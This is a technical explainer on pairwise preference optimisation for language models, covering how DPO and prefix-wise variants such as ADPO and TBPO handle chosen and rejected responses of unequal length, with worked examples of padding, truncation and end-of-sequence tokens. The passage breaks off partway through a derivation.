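# Handling unequal response lengths in pairwise preference optimisation for language models

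## Preference pairs, token scores and end-of-sequence tokens

Pairwise preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. Developers normally do this once a model can already write fluent text and follow instructions.

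The two responses in a preference pair rarely have the same length. How much trouble this causes depends on the loss. A loss that gives each whole response a single score can compare a 40-token response with a 400-token one without adjustment. A loss that compares the responses piece by piece needs a rule for what to do after the shorter one ends. Options include padding, masking, truncation and proportional division, and the choice can change what the model learns.

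### Tokens and the end of a response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) puts the vocabulary size at 32,000 to 128,000 entries. At each step the network computes a number, called a logit, for every entry. The softmax function exponentiates these numbers and divides each result by their total, which gives a probability for every possible next token. The system draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure.

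The end-of-sequence token, or EOS, is the vocabulary entry that means "stop". Like any other token, it has a probability at every position, and the response ends where the system draws it. EOS counts towards the length of a response, so a reply of three word tokens followed by EOS has four tokens. Training can raise or lower the probability of EOS at a given position, as it can for any other token, making the model more or less likely to stop there.

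*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes generation as a series of decisions in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The end-of-sequence (EOS) token leads to a terminal state, after which all rewards are zero. Any token that a training program adds after EOS is therefore not part of the response.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

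A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for an open-source training program, illustrates the format with the prompt "The sky is", the chosen response "blue." and the rejected response "green." The pair records which response was preferred, but not by how much or which words made the difference.

Learning from such records takes an assumption that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a judge prefers A is

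$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. A score difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 2 gives about 0.88, and a difference of −2 gives about 0.12. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on their difference.

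When the winner is known, one can fit the scores by minimising −log σ(chosen score − rejected score). The difference between the two scores is called the margin. The loss is almost zero when the margin is large and positive, and roughly equal to the margin's absolute value when it is large and negative.

### Direct Preference Optimization

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, the method from which many later pairwise losses derive. Before DPO, the standard method was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers fitted a separate reward model to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, then trained the language model to produce responses that scored a high reward, with a penalty, weighted by a constant β, for drifting away from a reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage,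 usually taken straight after supervised training on example answers.

This penalised problem has a known exact solution. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a response and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the probability of that response under the reference model. The best possible model is then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

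$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\bigl[\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\log Z(x)\bigr].$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But it depends only on the prompt, and both responses in a pair share the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes the difference. With the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, and without the term that cancels, each response has the score

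$$s(y)=\beta\,\bigl[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr],$$

and the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\bigl(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\bigr),$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. Training averages this over the dataset. No separate reward model remains. The score of a response is β times the logarithm of a ratio, namely its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model.

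A worked example from Roitman shows why dividing by the reference model's probability matters. The trained model gives a chosen answer a log-probability of −15.3 and a rejected answer −12.8, so the rejected answer is still more probable. The reference model gave them −16.1 and −12.5. Relative to the reference, the chosen answer has gained 0.8 and the rejected one has lost 0.3. With β at 0.1, this gives a positive margin of 0.11 and a loss of 0.64. At the start of training the two models are normally identical, so every score is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69.

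The gradient of the loss raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, both with the weight β·σ(−margin). The weight is large when the rejected response scores higher than the chosen one, and shrinks towards zero as the margin widens. Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising one probability and lowering the other without this weight, and on a summarisation task the resulting model wrote the word "when" over and over. They used a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. Hugging Face's program now offers fifteen types of loss, and their 2023 loss is still the default.

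### The loss written out by token

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Its logarithm is therefore a sum, and so is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models. Define the token log-ratio at position $i$ as

$$\ell_i=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})},$$

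where $y_{<i}$ stands for the preceding tokens of the same response. A value of +0.4 means that the trained model makes the token about 1.5 times as probable as the reference model does. For a chosen response of $N$ tokens and a rejected response of $M$ tokens, the DPO loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell^{\,w}_i-\beta\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell^{\,l}_j\right).$$

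This formula does not require $N$ to equal $M$. The additions inside the brackets produce a single number, and the log-sigmoid is applied once to that number. The code that Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023 has the same structure. Its loss function takes one log-probability per response, so the token scores are combined before the two responses are compared.

In their 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues derived the same expression in a different way. The original derivation treated the whole response as one action, whereas the later one treats each token as a separate action with its own reward, adds the rewards along each response and then applies the Bradley–Terry model. The two sums again have separate upper limits, so a token-level account of DPO does not by itself require matching positions.

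### An example pair

In an invented example, the chosen response has four tokens and the rejected response has six. The last token of each is EOS, and β is 1.

| Position | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| 2 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 4 | +0.3 (EOS) | −0.2 |
| 5 | none | −0.4 |
| 6 | none | −0.1 (EOS) |
| Sum | 0.8 | −1.1 |

The trained model makes the whole chosen response about 2.2 times as probable as the reference model does, and the whole rejected response about a third as probable. The margin is 0.8 − (−1.1) = 1.9. The sigmoid of 1.9 is about 0.870, so the DPO loss is −log 0.870, or about 0.139.

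The gradient weight is σ(−1.9), or about 0.13, and all ten tokens share it. A gradient step pushes up the log-probability of each of the four chosen tokens and pushes down that of each of the six rejected tokens. These include the two EOS tokens, so stopping becomes more likely after the third token of the chosen response and less likely after the fifth token of the rejected response. The weight is the same whether a token's log-probability has already moved in the right or the wrong direction. The chosen token at position 3 has a log-ratio of −0.1, yet its push is no stronger than its neighbours', because DPO has only one margin, and hence one weight, per pair.

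### Padding, unequal sums and matched positions

Three facts about length are easy to confuse here, and only one of them forces the two responses to have equal lengths.

Training software processes many sequences at once and usually stores them in a rectangular table of numbers, with one row per sequence. If the sequences differ in length, the software fills the shorter rows with padding tokens. In an example from *Handling multiple sequences*, a lesson in a Hugging Face online course, a small text classifier gives a two-token input the logits 0.58 and −0.41. After padding to three tokens, the same input gets 1.34 and −1.22, because the network processes the padding as text. Adding an attention mask, a row of ones and zeros marking which tokens to ignore, restores the original values.

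Hugging Face's DPO program has a setting that avoids padding by joining all the sequences in a batch into one long row, which leaves the loss unchanged. If the program does pad and the user has not set a padding token, it pads with EOS. In the example pair, the chosen row would then have EOS at positions 4, 5 and 6. The EOS at position 4 ends the response and counts towards its score. The other two are padding, and ordinary DPO uses a loss mask to exclude them from the sum.

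DPO sums token scores over each response, so the two sums have different numbers of terms when the responses differ in length. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, write the sums with separate limits and argue that the longer response can dominate the margin simply because it has more terms. This could bias what the model learns, but the loss is still well defined for any pair of lengths.

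Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, write the DPO margin as one sum over positions 1 to $T$, with a chosen and a rejected term at each position. They assume that responses are padded on the right to a common length, as in practical implementations. The single sum gives the same result as separate sums for the two responses, as long as padded positions contribute zero. This notation can make it look as if DPO compares the responses at every position, but grouping the terms this way does not change the margin.

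**Some losses match positions.** A loss that applies a log-sigmoid at every position and adds up the results, such as the prefix-wise loss of Oi and colleagues, needs both a chosen and a rejected term at each position, so it requires equal lengths. In the example, positions 1 to 4 have both terms. Positions 5 and 6 have only the rejected values −0.4 and −0.1, so the loss is undefined there until someone assigns chosen values to those positions.

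### Win rates on AlpacaEval 2

Much of the experimental evidence on these methods comes from AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of how well a model follows instructions. The tested model and a fixed baseline, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, each answer the same 805 instructions. A judge model, also GPT-4 Turbo, then compares the two answers to each instruction. The raw win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the tested model's answer, as a percentage, so a score of 50 means parity with the baseline.

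The judge tends to favour longer answers, which complicates tests of how training handles length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured the effect by asking models to be brief or detailed. The baseline model's raw win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be brief and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed.

Their remedy, the length-controlled win rate, estimates what the score would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences with one term for the model, one for the length difference and one for the instruction's difficulty. They then set the length term to zero and recompute the average. This narrowed the baseline's range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. An older GPT-4 version, whose answers averaged little more than half the baseline's length, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%.

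The adjustment is a statistical estimate and does not remove all sensitivity to length. The same older GPT-4 still rose from 21.6% with the brief instruction to 33.8% with the detailed one. However, the adjustment raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human users' votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. If a model's raw rate rises but its length-controlled rate does not, the model has probably just become wordier. Both rates also depend on the judge. EvalScope's *alpaca eval*, a guide to running the test, names gpt-4-1106-preview as the default judge, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed that model for shutdown on 26 March 2026. Published scores remain comparable where the papers used the same judge and baseline, but a new run needs a different judge.

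## Why comparing prefixes requires equal lengths

DPO assumes that a judge compares two finished responses. Its original derivation treats each response as a single object until nearly the end, even though language models are autoregressive, meaning they produce each token from the ones before it. Oi and colleagues remove this mismatch in Autoregressive DPO (ADPO) by assuming a comparison at every prefix, but this creates the need for equal lengths.

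### Deriving the prefix-wise loss

ADPO begins with a reward for prefixes. Write $r^*(x,y_{\le i})$ for the reward of the first $i$ tokens of response $y$. Over a response of $T$ tokens, these rewards add up to the reward of the whole:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{T}r^*(x,y_{\le i}).$$

Each prefix reward is therefore the amount that token $i$ contributes, given the tokens before it. It is not a running total.

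The next step applies the Bradley–Terry model at each position. The probability that the chosen prefix beats the rejected prefix with the same number of tokens is

$$P_i=\sigma\bigl(r^*(x,y^w_{\le i})-r^*(x,y^l_{\le i})\bigr),$$

and the probability of the recorded preference is the product $P_1P_2\cdots P_T$. The chosen response has to win at every position. This is a demanding condition: if all rewards are zero and $T$ is 4, the product is 1/16, and it is also 1/16 for the opposite preference. The remaining 14/16 belongs to mixed results, which a dataset with one label per pair cannot record.

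To replace rewards with model probabilities, ADPO repeats DPO's argument one token at a time. The best model for a given prefix reward is

$$\pi^*(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\,e^{\,r^*(x,y_{\le i})/\beta}}{Z(x,y_{<i})}.$$

Solving for the reward gives β times the token log-ratio, plus β log $Z(x,y_{<i})$. In DPO, the corresponding term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels between the two responses. Here it also depends on the preceding tokens, which differ once the responses diverge, so it need not cancel.

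Oi and colleagues handle the constant by choosing the version of the reward for which $Z$ equals 1. In effect, this subtracts from each token's reward a kind of average over all the tokens that could have stood in its place. The amount subtracted depends only on the preceding tokens, so the best model for a given reward stays the same, but the preference model changes because the chosen and rejected sides lose different amounts.

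With the constants gone, the negative logarithm of the product is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADPO}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\ell^{\,w}_i-\beta\ell^{\,l}_i\bigr).$$

Compared with the DPO loss, the sum has moved outside the log-sigmoid.

Term $i$ contains only the log-ratio of token $i$, not the accumulated score of the first $i$ tokens, so the word "prefix" can mislead. In the example pair, the margin at position 3 is 0.2, while the first three tokens together have a margin of 0.9. Earlier tokens affect the third term only because the model's probability for the third token depends on them.

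### The argument for equal lengths

The requirement follows from three premises:

1. Each factor compares the first $i$ tokens of one response with the first $i$ tokens of the other.
2. A response that ended after $N$ tokens has no prefix of $N+1$ tokens.
3. The product has a single upper limit $T$ for both responses. In the proof by Oi and colleagues, $T$ is the larger of the two lengths.

If the lengths differ, some factors in the product have only one side. Someone designing the loss must supply the missing side, as padding does (ADPO's token-level version adds EOS tokens), drop the factor, as truncation does, or change what the index $i$ counts, as proportional division does.

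At the four positions that both responses in the example have, the loss needs no such rule. With β at 1 it gives:

| Position | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Loss term | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 2 | +0.2 | +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 4 | +0.3 (EOS) | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Sum | 0.8 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 2.15 | |

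The margins add up to 1.4, compared with 1.9 for DPO. The difference of 0.5 comes from the rejected tokens at positions 5 and 6, which have no counterparts in the chosen response. Each position also has its own gradient weight, whereas DPO uses a single weight of 0.13 for all of them. Position 2 has the largest weight because the chosen response's lead is smallest there.

At position 4, the loss compares the chosen response's end-of-sequence (EOS) token with an ordinary token in the middle of the rejected response. It does so only because both tokens come fourth, even though deciding whether to stop is quite different from deciding which word to write next.

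The loss also grows with the number of positions. When training starts, every margin is zero, so every term is log 2. A pair with four positions therefore has a loss of about 2.8, and a pair with 400 has a loss of about 277, while DPO starts at 0.69 for both. The rule for one-sided positions thus affects how much a pair counts relative to others in the dataset.

### Token length and feedback length

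Oi and colleagues distinguish two measures of a response's length. Token length is the number of tokens in the response, and feedback length is the number of units the preference model compares. The two are equal if each token is a unit, but a unit can also be a longer stretch of text.

DPO is the case in which every response has a feedback length of one, meaning that the whole response is treated as one unit, however many tokens it has. Oi and colleagues trace this to the practice of asking a judge for a verdict on a complete response, which amounts to mapping the text to a single number. They suggest that this practice led most later methods to keep the sum inside the log-sigmoid.

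The two responses must have equal feedback lengths, but their token lengths can differ. In the example, the responses have 4 and 6 tokens. DPO gives both a feedback length of 1, so no factor lacks a side. Token-level ADPO gives them feedback lengths of 4 and 6, so two factors have no chosen side. ADPO's proportional version makes the feedback lengths equal by dividing both responses into the same number of parts.

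### Token-level methods with a single comparison

Several methods work with individual tokens but compare whole responses, so they have a feedback length of one and need no matching. Their derivations show why whole responses are easier to compare than single positions.

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO token by token in 2024, using the value of a state, meaning the best penalised reward obtainable from that point on. Write $V_i$ for the value after $i$ tokens. For the optimal model, the reward of token $i$ is then

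$$r_i=\beta\ell_i+V_{i-1}-V_i.$$

Adding the rewards along a response cancels the intermediate values, since each appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The value after EOS is zero, so only $V_0$, the value of the bare prompt, remains. Both responses share $V_0$, so it cancels when one sum is subtracted from the other, whatever their lengths. *MuSC* (2025), a paper on teaching models to follow complex instructions, gives this derivation for responses of $N$ and $M$ tokens. But the reward at a single position keeps the values before and after its token, and these generally differ between the chosen and rejected responses.

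Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, ran into the same difficulty while deriving their method, TDPO. Their normalising constants depend on the prefix and don't cancel between responses. They got rid of them by scoring each token by its advantage, which is how much better the token is than the reference model's average choice at that prefix. What remains is a term built from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For each response, TDPO adds up the KL divergence from the reference model to the trained model at every prefix. Its loss is

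$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}}=-\log\sigma\bigl(m+\beta K_w-\beta K_l\bigr),$$

where $m$ is the DPO margin and $K_w$ and $K_l$ are the two totals. This is the first version of the method. In the example, $K_w$ would have four terms and $K_l$ six. Both totals are complete before the single log-sigmoid, so the mismatch causes no trouble.

Other methods change how much each token counts. *TIS-DPO* (2024) gives every token an importance weight. *TGDPO* (2025) uses token-level rewards to guide training. Its derivation leaves a term that doesn't depend on the model being trained, and the paper proves that the loss can omit this term. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) multiplies each log-ratio by a weight and by the length of its response. If every weight is one divided by that length, the result is ordinary DPO. All of these methods put two separately computed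 sums into one sigmoid.

### Whether equal positions are comparable

The argument for equal lengths depends on the $i$th tokens of the two responses being sensible to compare, but often they aren't. Suppose the chosen response is "The capital is Canberra" and the rejected one is "Well the capital is Sydney", with one token per word and an EOS at the end of each. The extra word at the start of the rejected response shifts every later token by one position, so the loss pairs "The" with "Well", "capital" with "the", "is" with "capital", "Canberra" with "is", and the chosen response's EOS with "Sydney", the actual mistake.

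Poorly matched tokens do less harm than it seems, because the loss computes each log-ratio from the token's own prefix. It doesn't evaluate "Canberra" as a continuation of "Well the capital". The loss always pushes the chosen token's probability up and the rejected token's down, and the pairing affects only how strongly. But that strength is the main thing a prefix-wise loss adds to DPO, so a poor match weakens the case for using one.

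Comparing equal stretches of behaviour predates DPO. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which was better. The experimenters cut the clips in each pair to the same number of steps, 25 in the Atari games and between 15 and 60 in the robotics tasks, where each clip lasted 1.5 seconds. They also removed variable-length episodes, because ending an episode when a robot falls over gives away information about the task. Their preference model summed the rewards over each clip and compared the two sums once, so the formula would also have worked with clips of unequal length.

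Clips of equal length were still not fully comparable because they generally began in different situations, which, as Christiano and colleagues noted, made the human choices harder to interpret. For the Atari games, they told raters to judge only what happened in the clip and not to worry about how the player had got into its situation, for instance whether it had more lives left.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, examined what information is lost when a preference model uses only the rewards within a segment. They also assumed segments of equal length. In one of their examples, one car is speeding towards a wall but has not hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher summed reward because its segment ends before the penalty, but most people would presumably prefer the second.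 Knox and colleagues proposed scoring segments by regret, which measures how far the decisions fell short of the best available ones and so takes account of where a segment starts and ends.

They also identified a case in which summed reward and regret agree, where both segments start in the same state, both end in a terminal state, and each action has only one possible outcome. Two whole responses to the same prompt meet all three conditions, because both start from that prompt, both end with EOS, and adding a given token to a given text always gives the same result. Two tokens from the middle of different responses meet only the last condition, even if they are at the same position.

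ADPO partly avoids this problem. Its reward compares each token with the alternatives at the same prefix, which makes it closer to regret than to plain reward. But it still assumes that a judge's preference at position $i$ depends only on how good each token was given its prefix, not on how good the two prefixes already were.

### A weight for the difference in state

*TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, May 2026) drops that assumption. Its method, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), also makes a Bradley–Terry comparison at each position, but it treats the two tokens as choices made in different states and adds a weight $w_t$ to correct for the difference.

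In the variant called TBPO-Q, the score of a token is the total reward to expect if the model writes that token and the reference model finishes the response. This score includes the prospects of the prefix. The margin at position $t$ becomes

$$m_t=\beta\ell^{\,w}_t-\beta\ell^{\,l}_t-\beta\log w_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{Z(x,y^l_{<t})}{Z(x,y^w_{<t})}.$$

$Z$ is the same kind of normalising constant that ADPO sets to 1. It is large when good continuations are likely. If the chosen prefix is already the better one, $w_t$ is below 1 and the margin grows. The state then accounts for part of the preference, and the loss produces a smaller update for the two tokens.

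Suppose $Z$ is twice as large for the chosen prefix as for the rejected one at position 2 of the example. Then $w_2$ is 0.5, and the margin rises from 0.1 to 0.79. With a log-sigmoid loss, the gradient weight falls from 0.48 to 0.31. At position 1, both prefixes are just the prompt, so $w_1$ is exactly 1.

Computing $Z$ exactly is impractical, so TBPO-Q uses a small network to estimate log $Z$ for each prefix. The network has one hidden layer and takes the language model's final internal state as input. It trains alongside the language model, but its gradients do not update the language model.

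TBPO-A scores tokens by their advantage instead, as TDPO does. This removes $Z$ from the formula and leaves a difference of KL divergences:

$$w_t=\exp\bigl(\mathrm{KL}^{\,l}_t-\mathrm{KL}^{\,w}_t\bigr).$$

Each divergence is measured from the reference model to the optimal model at one prefix. Since the optimal model is unknown, Nguyen and colleagues use the current trained model in its place. They estimate the divergence from a token drawn from the reference model, as $r-1-\log r$, where $r$ is the trained model's probability for the token divided by the reference model's. A token that has become 1.5 times as probable gives an estimate of about 0.09, and an unchanged token gives zero. If two responses had equal lengths, the TBPO-A margins over all positions would add up to exactly TDPO's margin. TBPO-A compares the responses at each position before adding, whereas TDPO compares them after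 adding.

TBPO meets the equal-length requirement by stopping at the end of the shorter response, which drops the one-sided factors. In the example, it would use positions 1 to 4 and ignore the last two rejected tokens. It then averages its terms over the positions used, which removes ADPO's tendency to give pairs with more positions a larger loss.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the weight by training a version of TBPO with $w_t$ fixed at 1. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. The average covers six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, including GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

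| Method | Average | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 63.82 | 68.67 |
| DPO | 66.24 | 74.20 |
| TIS-DPO | 66.82 | 75.12 |
| TDPO | 67.91 | 75.10 |
| TBPO, $w_t$ fixed at 1 | 68.37 | 76.23 |
| TBPO-Q | 70.38 | 78.92 |
| TBPO-A | 70.50 | 79.22 |

Without the weight, TBPO beats DPO by 2.1 points on average, and the weight adds about two more. Both TBPO-Q and TBPO-A score higher than the fixed version on all six benchmarks, which makes a chance result less likely. However, several of the gaps are not much larger than the standard errors on the smaller tests, which are 1 to 1.5 points. The two estimators score almost the same, so having a correction seems to matter more than the method used to compute it.

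Unlike ADPO, the fixed version averages instead of summing and ignores everything after the shorter response ends. It also replaces the log-sigmoid with a related function from a family based on Bregman divergences, a general way of measuring the error in an estimated ratio. With the settings used in the experiments, the push on a position never falls below half its initial strength, whereas the log-sigmoid's push fades towards zero as the margin grows. Neither paper tests the other's method, so the ablation supports a state correction within TBPO but does not show how much one would help ADPO.

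The advantage over DPO was smaller on Mistral 7B, where TBPO-Q averaged 60.95 and TBPO-A 60.73, against 59.30 for DPO and 58.41 for TDPO. Nguyen and colleagues also used two judge models to compare the Llama models' answers with the preferred answers in a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. The judges preferred TBPO-A's answers on 96% and 98% of 200 prompts, and DPO's on 88% and 86%. TBPO's answers were also shorter, so a bias towards longer answers can't explain the result. Training took moderately longer, at 2 hours 38 minutes for TBPO-A and 2 hours 52 minutes for TBPO-Q, compared with 1 hour 52 minutes for DPO. Nguyen and colleagues leave pairs with extreme response lengths to future work, which is a significant gap because the method discards whatever lies beyond the length of the shorter response.

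### Whether a label holds for every prefix

Even with a perfect correction for state, a prefix-wise loss can train on wrong labels, because the judge compared whole responses and the verdict may not hold for every pair of prefixes. Suppose the question is "What is 17 times 6?", the chosen response is "At a guess 100, but 60 plus 42 makes 102," and the rejected response is "10 times 6 is 60, 7 times 6 is 42, so the total is 112." The rejected response is better until its last number, so a model that favours the chosen response at every position gets most of this pair wrong.

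Nobody has judged the prefixes in an ordinary preference dataset, whereas the raters in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues watched the clips they compared. Oi and colleagues call it unrealistic to ask users to evaluate incomplete responses. They prove that any reward for whole responses can be split into prefix rewards, but there are many ways to split it, and a label for the whole response doesn't determine which is right. The choice of split changes the result of the prefix-wise model. If a total margin of 1.4 is spread evenly over four positions, the product of the four factors is 0.118. If all of it falls on the last token, the product is 0.100.

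Nguyen and colleagues reply that TBPO compares each token in the context of a growing prefix, rather than simply copying the label to every token. The state weight keeps the loss from attributing the whole difference between two responses to a single step. They concede that a naive division into positions could favour choices that look good locally but lead to a worse response overall. They describe TBPO as a surrogate for the preference over whole responses, and do not assume that better local choices always produce a better response.

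This answers only part of the objection. The weight can change the strength of a push but not its direction, so the correct "60" in the rejected calculation still becomes less likely. DPO has this flaw too, since it pushes down every token of a rejected response. But under DPO, a wide margin at the final number weakens the push on the whole pair, including the correct opening. Under ADPO's loss, the opening has its own margins, and the push on it continues until those are wide as well.

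In practice, the margins grow unevenly. Oi and colleagues tracked them while training Llama 3 8B on mathematics. Early in training, the gap between chosen and rejected tokens was largest in the middle and later parts of the responses. It then moved towards the beginning, and by the end of training was concentrated in the last few steps, which contain the answer. So a prefix-wise loss can separate responses mainly where they really differ, even though its preference model assumes a win at every position. These results are averages over one task in which a wrong answer usually has an identifiable wrong step, so the pattern may not carry over to open-ended writing.

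Another experiment by Nguyen and colleagues bears indirectly on the objection. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 10% of the training pairs for Llama 3 8B, and the average score fell by about three points, to 67.47 for TBPO-Q and 67.63 for TBPO-A. Both still scored higher than DPO and slightly lower than TDPO when those two methods were trained on clean data. TBPO evidently tolerates a moderate number of wrong labels. However, the swaps were random, while labels that are wrong for a prefix may well be wrong systematically, for example whenever a good answer starts slowly.

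## Padding the shorter response with end-of-sequence tokens

The most direct way to give both responses a token at every position is to append EOS tokens to the shorter one until the lengths match. Oi and colleagues do this in the "static family" of ADPO losses. Padding keeps every real token in the loss, but it can train the model on tokens that were in neither response.

### Windows of k tokens

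Let $T$ be the length of the longer response. After padding, both responses have $T$ tokens. The static family then cuts each response, from the start, into $\lceil T/k\rceil$ windows of $k$ tokens. If $k$ doesn't divide $T$, the last window is shorter.

The score of a window, $S(i)$, is the sum of the token log-ratios inside it. The loss compares the two responses window by window:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{static}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{\lceil T/k\rceil}\log\sigma\bigl(\beta S^{w}(i)-\beta S^{l}(i)\bigr).$$

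With $k=1$, each window is a single token. With $k$ equal to $T$ or more, there is one window and one comparison, as in DPO. Oi and colleagues tested windows of 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens.

In the example pair, the chosen response receives two added EOS tokens, at positions 5 and 6. Suppose for now that their log-ratios are zero. With $k=2$, the chosen windows score 0.6, 0.2 and 0, and the rejected windows score −0.1, −0.5 and −0.5. With β at 1, the results for several window sizes are:

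| k | Windows | Margins | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 3.31 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.4, 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.14 |

The margins in every row add up to 1.9, the DPO margin. The window size only determines how many of them the loss adds together before applying the log-sigmoid. All tokens in a window share one gradient weight, so real tokens get the same weight as any added tokens in their window. With $k=3$, for example, the second window of the chosen response would contain the real EOS token and both added ones.

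### The first EOS and the added ones

The padded chosen response ends in three EOS tokens. Generation stops at the first of these (position 4), so the other two never occur when the model is used.

The network can still compute a probability for a second EOS, because it produces a distribution for any token sequence it receives, but that probability doesn't affect any answer.

The probability a model initially gives to a second EOS depends on its earlier training. A model trained on documents joined end to end, with EOS as the separator, will give a second EOS a low probability because each EOS was followed by a new document. A model already trained on runs of EOS padding may give it a probability close to 1. In both cases the log-ratio is zero when preference training begins.

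### What scored padding optimises

A training program can mask the added tokens, which fixes their log-ratios at zero and blocks their gradients, or it can score them like any other token. If it scores them, write $a_5$ for the log-ratio of the added EOS at position 5. The rejected token there has a log-ratio of −0.4, so the loss term is

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(a_5-(-0.4)\bigr)=-\log\sigma(a_5+0.4).$$

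At $a_5=0$, the margin is 0.4 and the gradient weight is σ(−0.4), or about 0.40. At position 6, the margin is 0.1 and the weight is about 0.48. Both weights fall within the range for the first four positions, 0.35 to 0.48. Each weight applies to both tokens in its comparison, so the gradient lowers the log-probability of a real token in the rejected response and raises that of EOS after EOS with equal strength.

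The effect of this second push on the model depends on $q$, the current probability of EOS after EOS. A small increase in the logit for EOS raises log $q$ by $1-q$ times that increase, so the push on the logit is almost zero when $q$ is 0.99 and nearly at full strength when $q$ is 0.01.

The starting value also limits the final log-ratio. A probability can't exceed 1, so $a_5$ can't exceed log(1/$q_{\text{ref}}$), where $q_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability. The table shows position 5 if training raises $q$ to 1 and leaves the rejected token's log-ratio at −0.4.

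| Reference probability of EOS after EOS | Highest possible log-ratio | Margin at position 5 | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.09 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 5.01 | 0.007 |

In the last row, the model has almost eliminated the loss at position 5 by learning to repeat EOS, which doesn't change its answers. The rejected token at that position shares the weight, so the push to lower its probability has dropped from 0.40 to 0.007. Padding is supposed to keep the end of the longer response in the loss, but if the program scores the padding, the model can learn the padding instead, and the real tokens opposite it then have little influence.

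### When the rejected response is shorter

If we swap the labels, the six-token response becomes the chosen one and the padded four-token response becomes the rejected one. Every margin changes sign. At positions 5 and 6, the margins are −0.4 and −0.1, and the weights are about 0.60 and 0.52. The gradient pushes up the probability of the last two real tokens of the chosen response, including its final EOS, and pushes down the probability of EOS after EOS.

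A log-ratio has an upper limit but no lower one, so the model can keep reducing the loss by lowering $q$. If $q$ falls from 0.99 to 0.01, the log-ratio of the added EOS falls to about −4.6, and the margin at position 5 rises from −0.4 to 4.2. The weight drops from 0.60 to 0.015, although the chosen response's fifth token has not become any more likely.

A dataset normally contains pairs of both kinds, so scored padding pushes the same sort of prediction up in some pairs and down in others. Consider a model that treats everything after EOS alike and has one log-ratio $a$ for all added tokens. Let $f$ be the share of added tokens on the chosen side, and ignore the log-ratios of the real tokens opposite them. The average loss is then

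$$-f\log\sigma(a)-(1-f)\log\sigma(-a),$$

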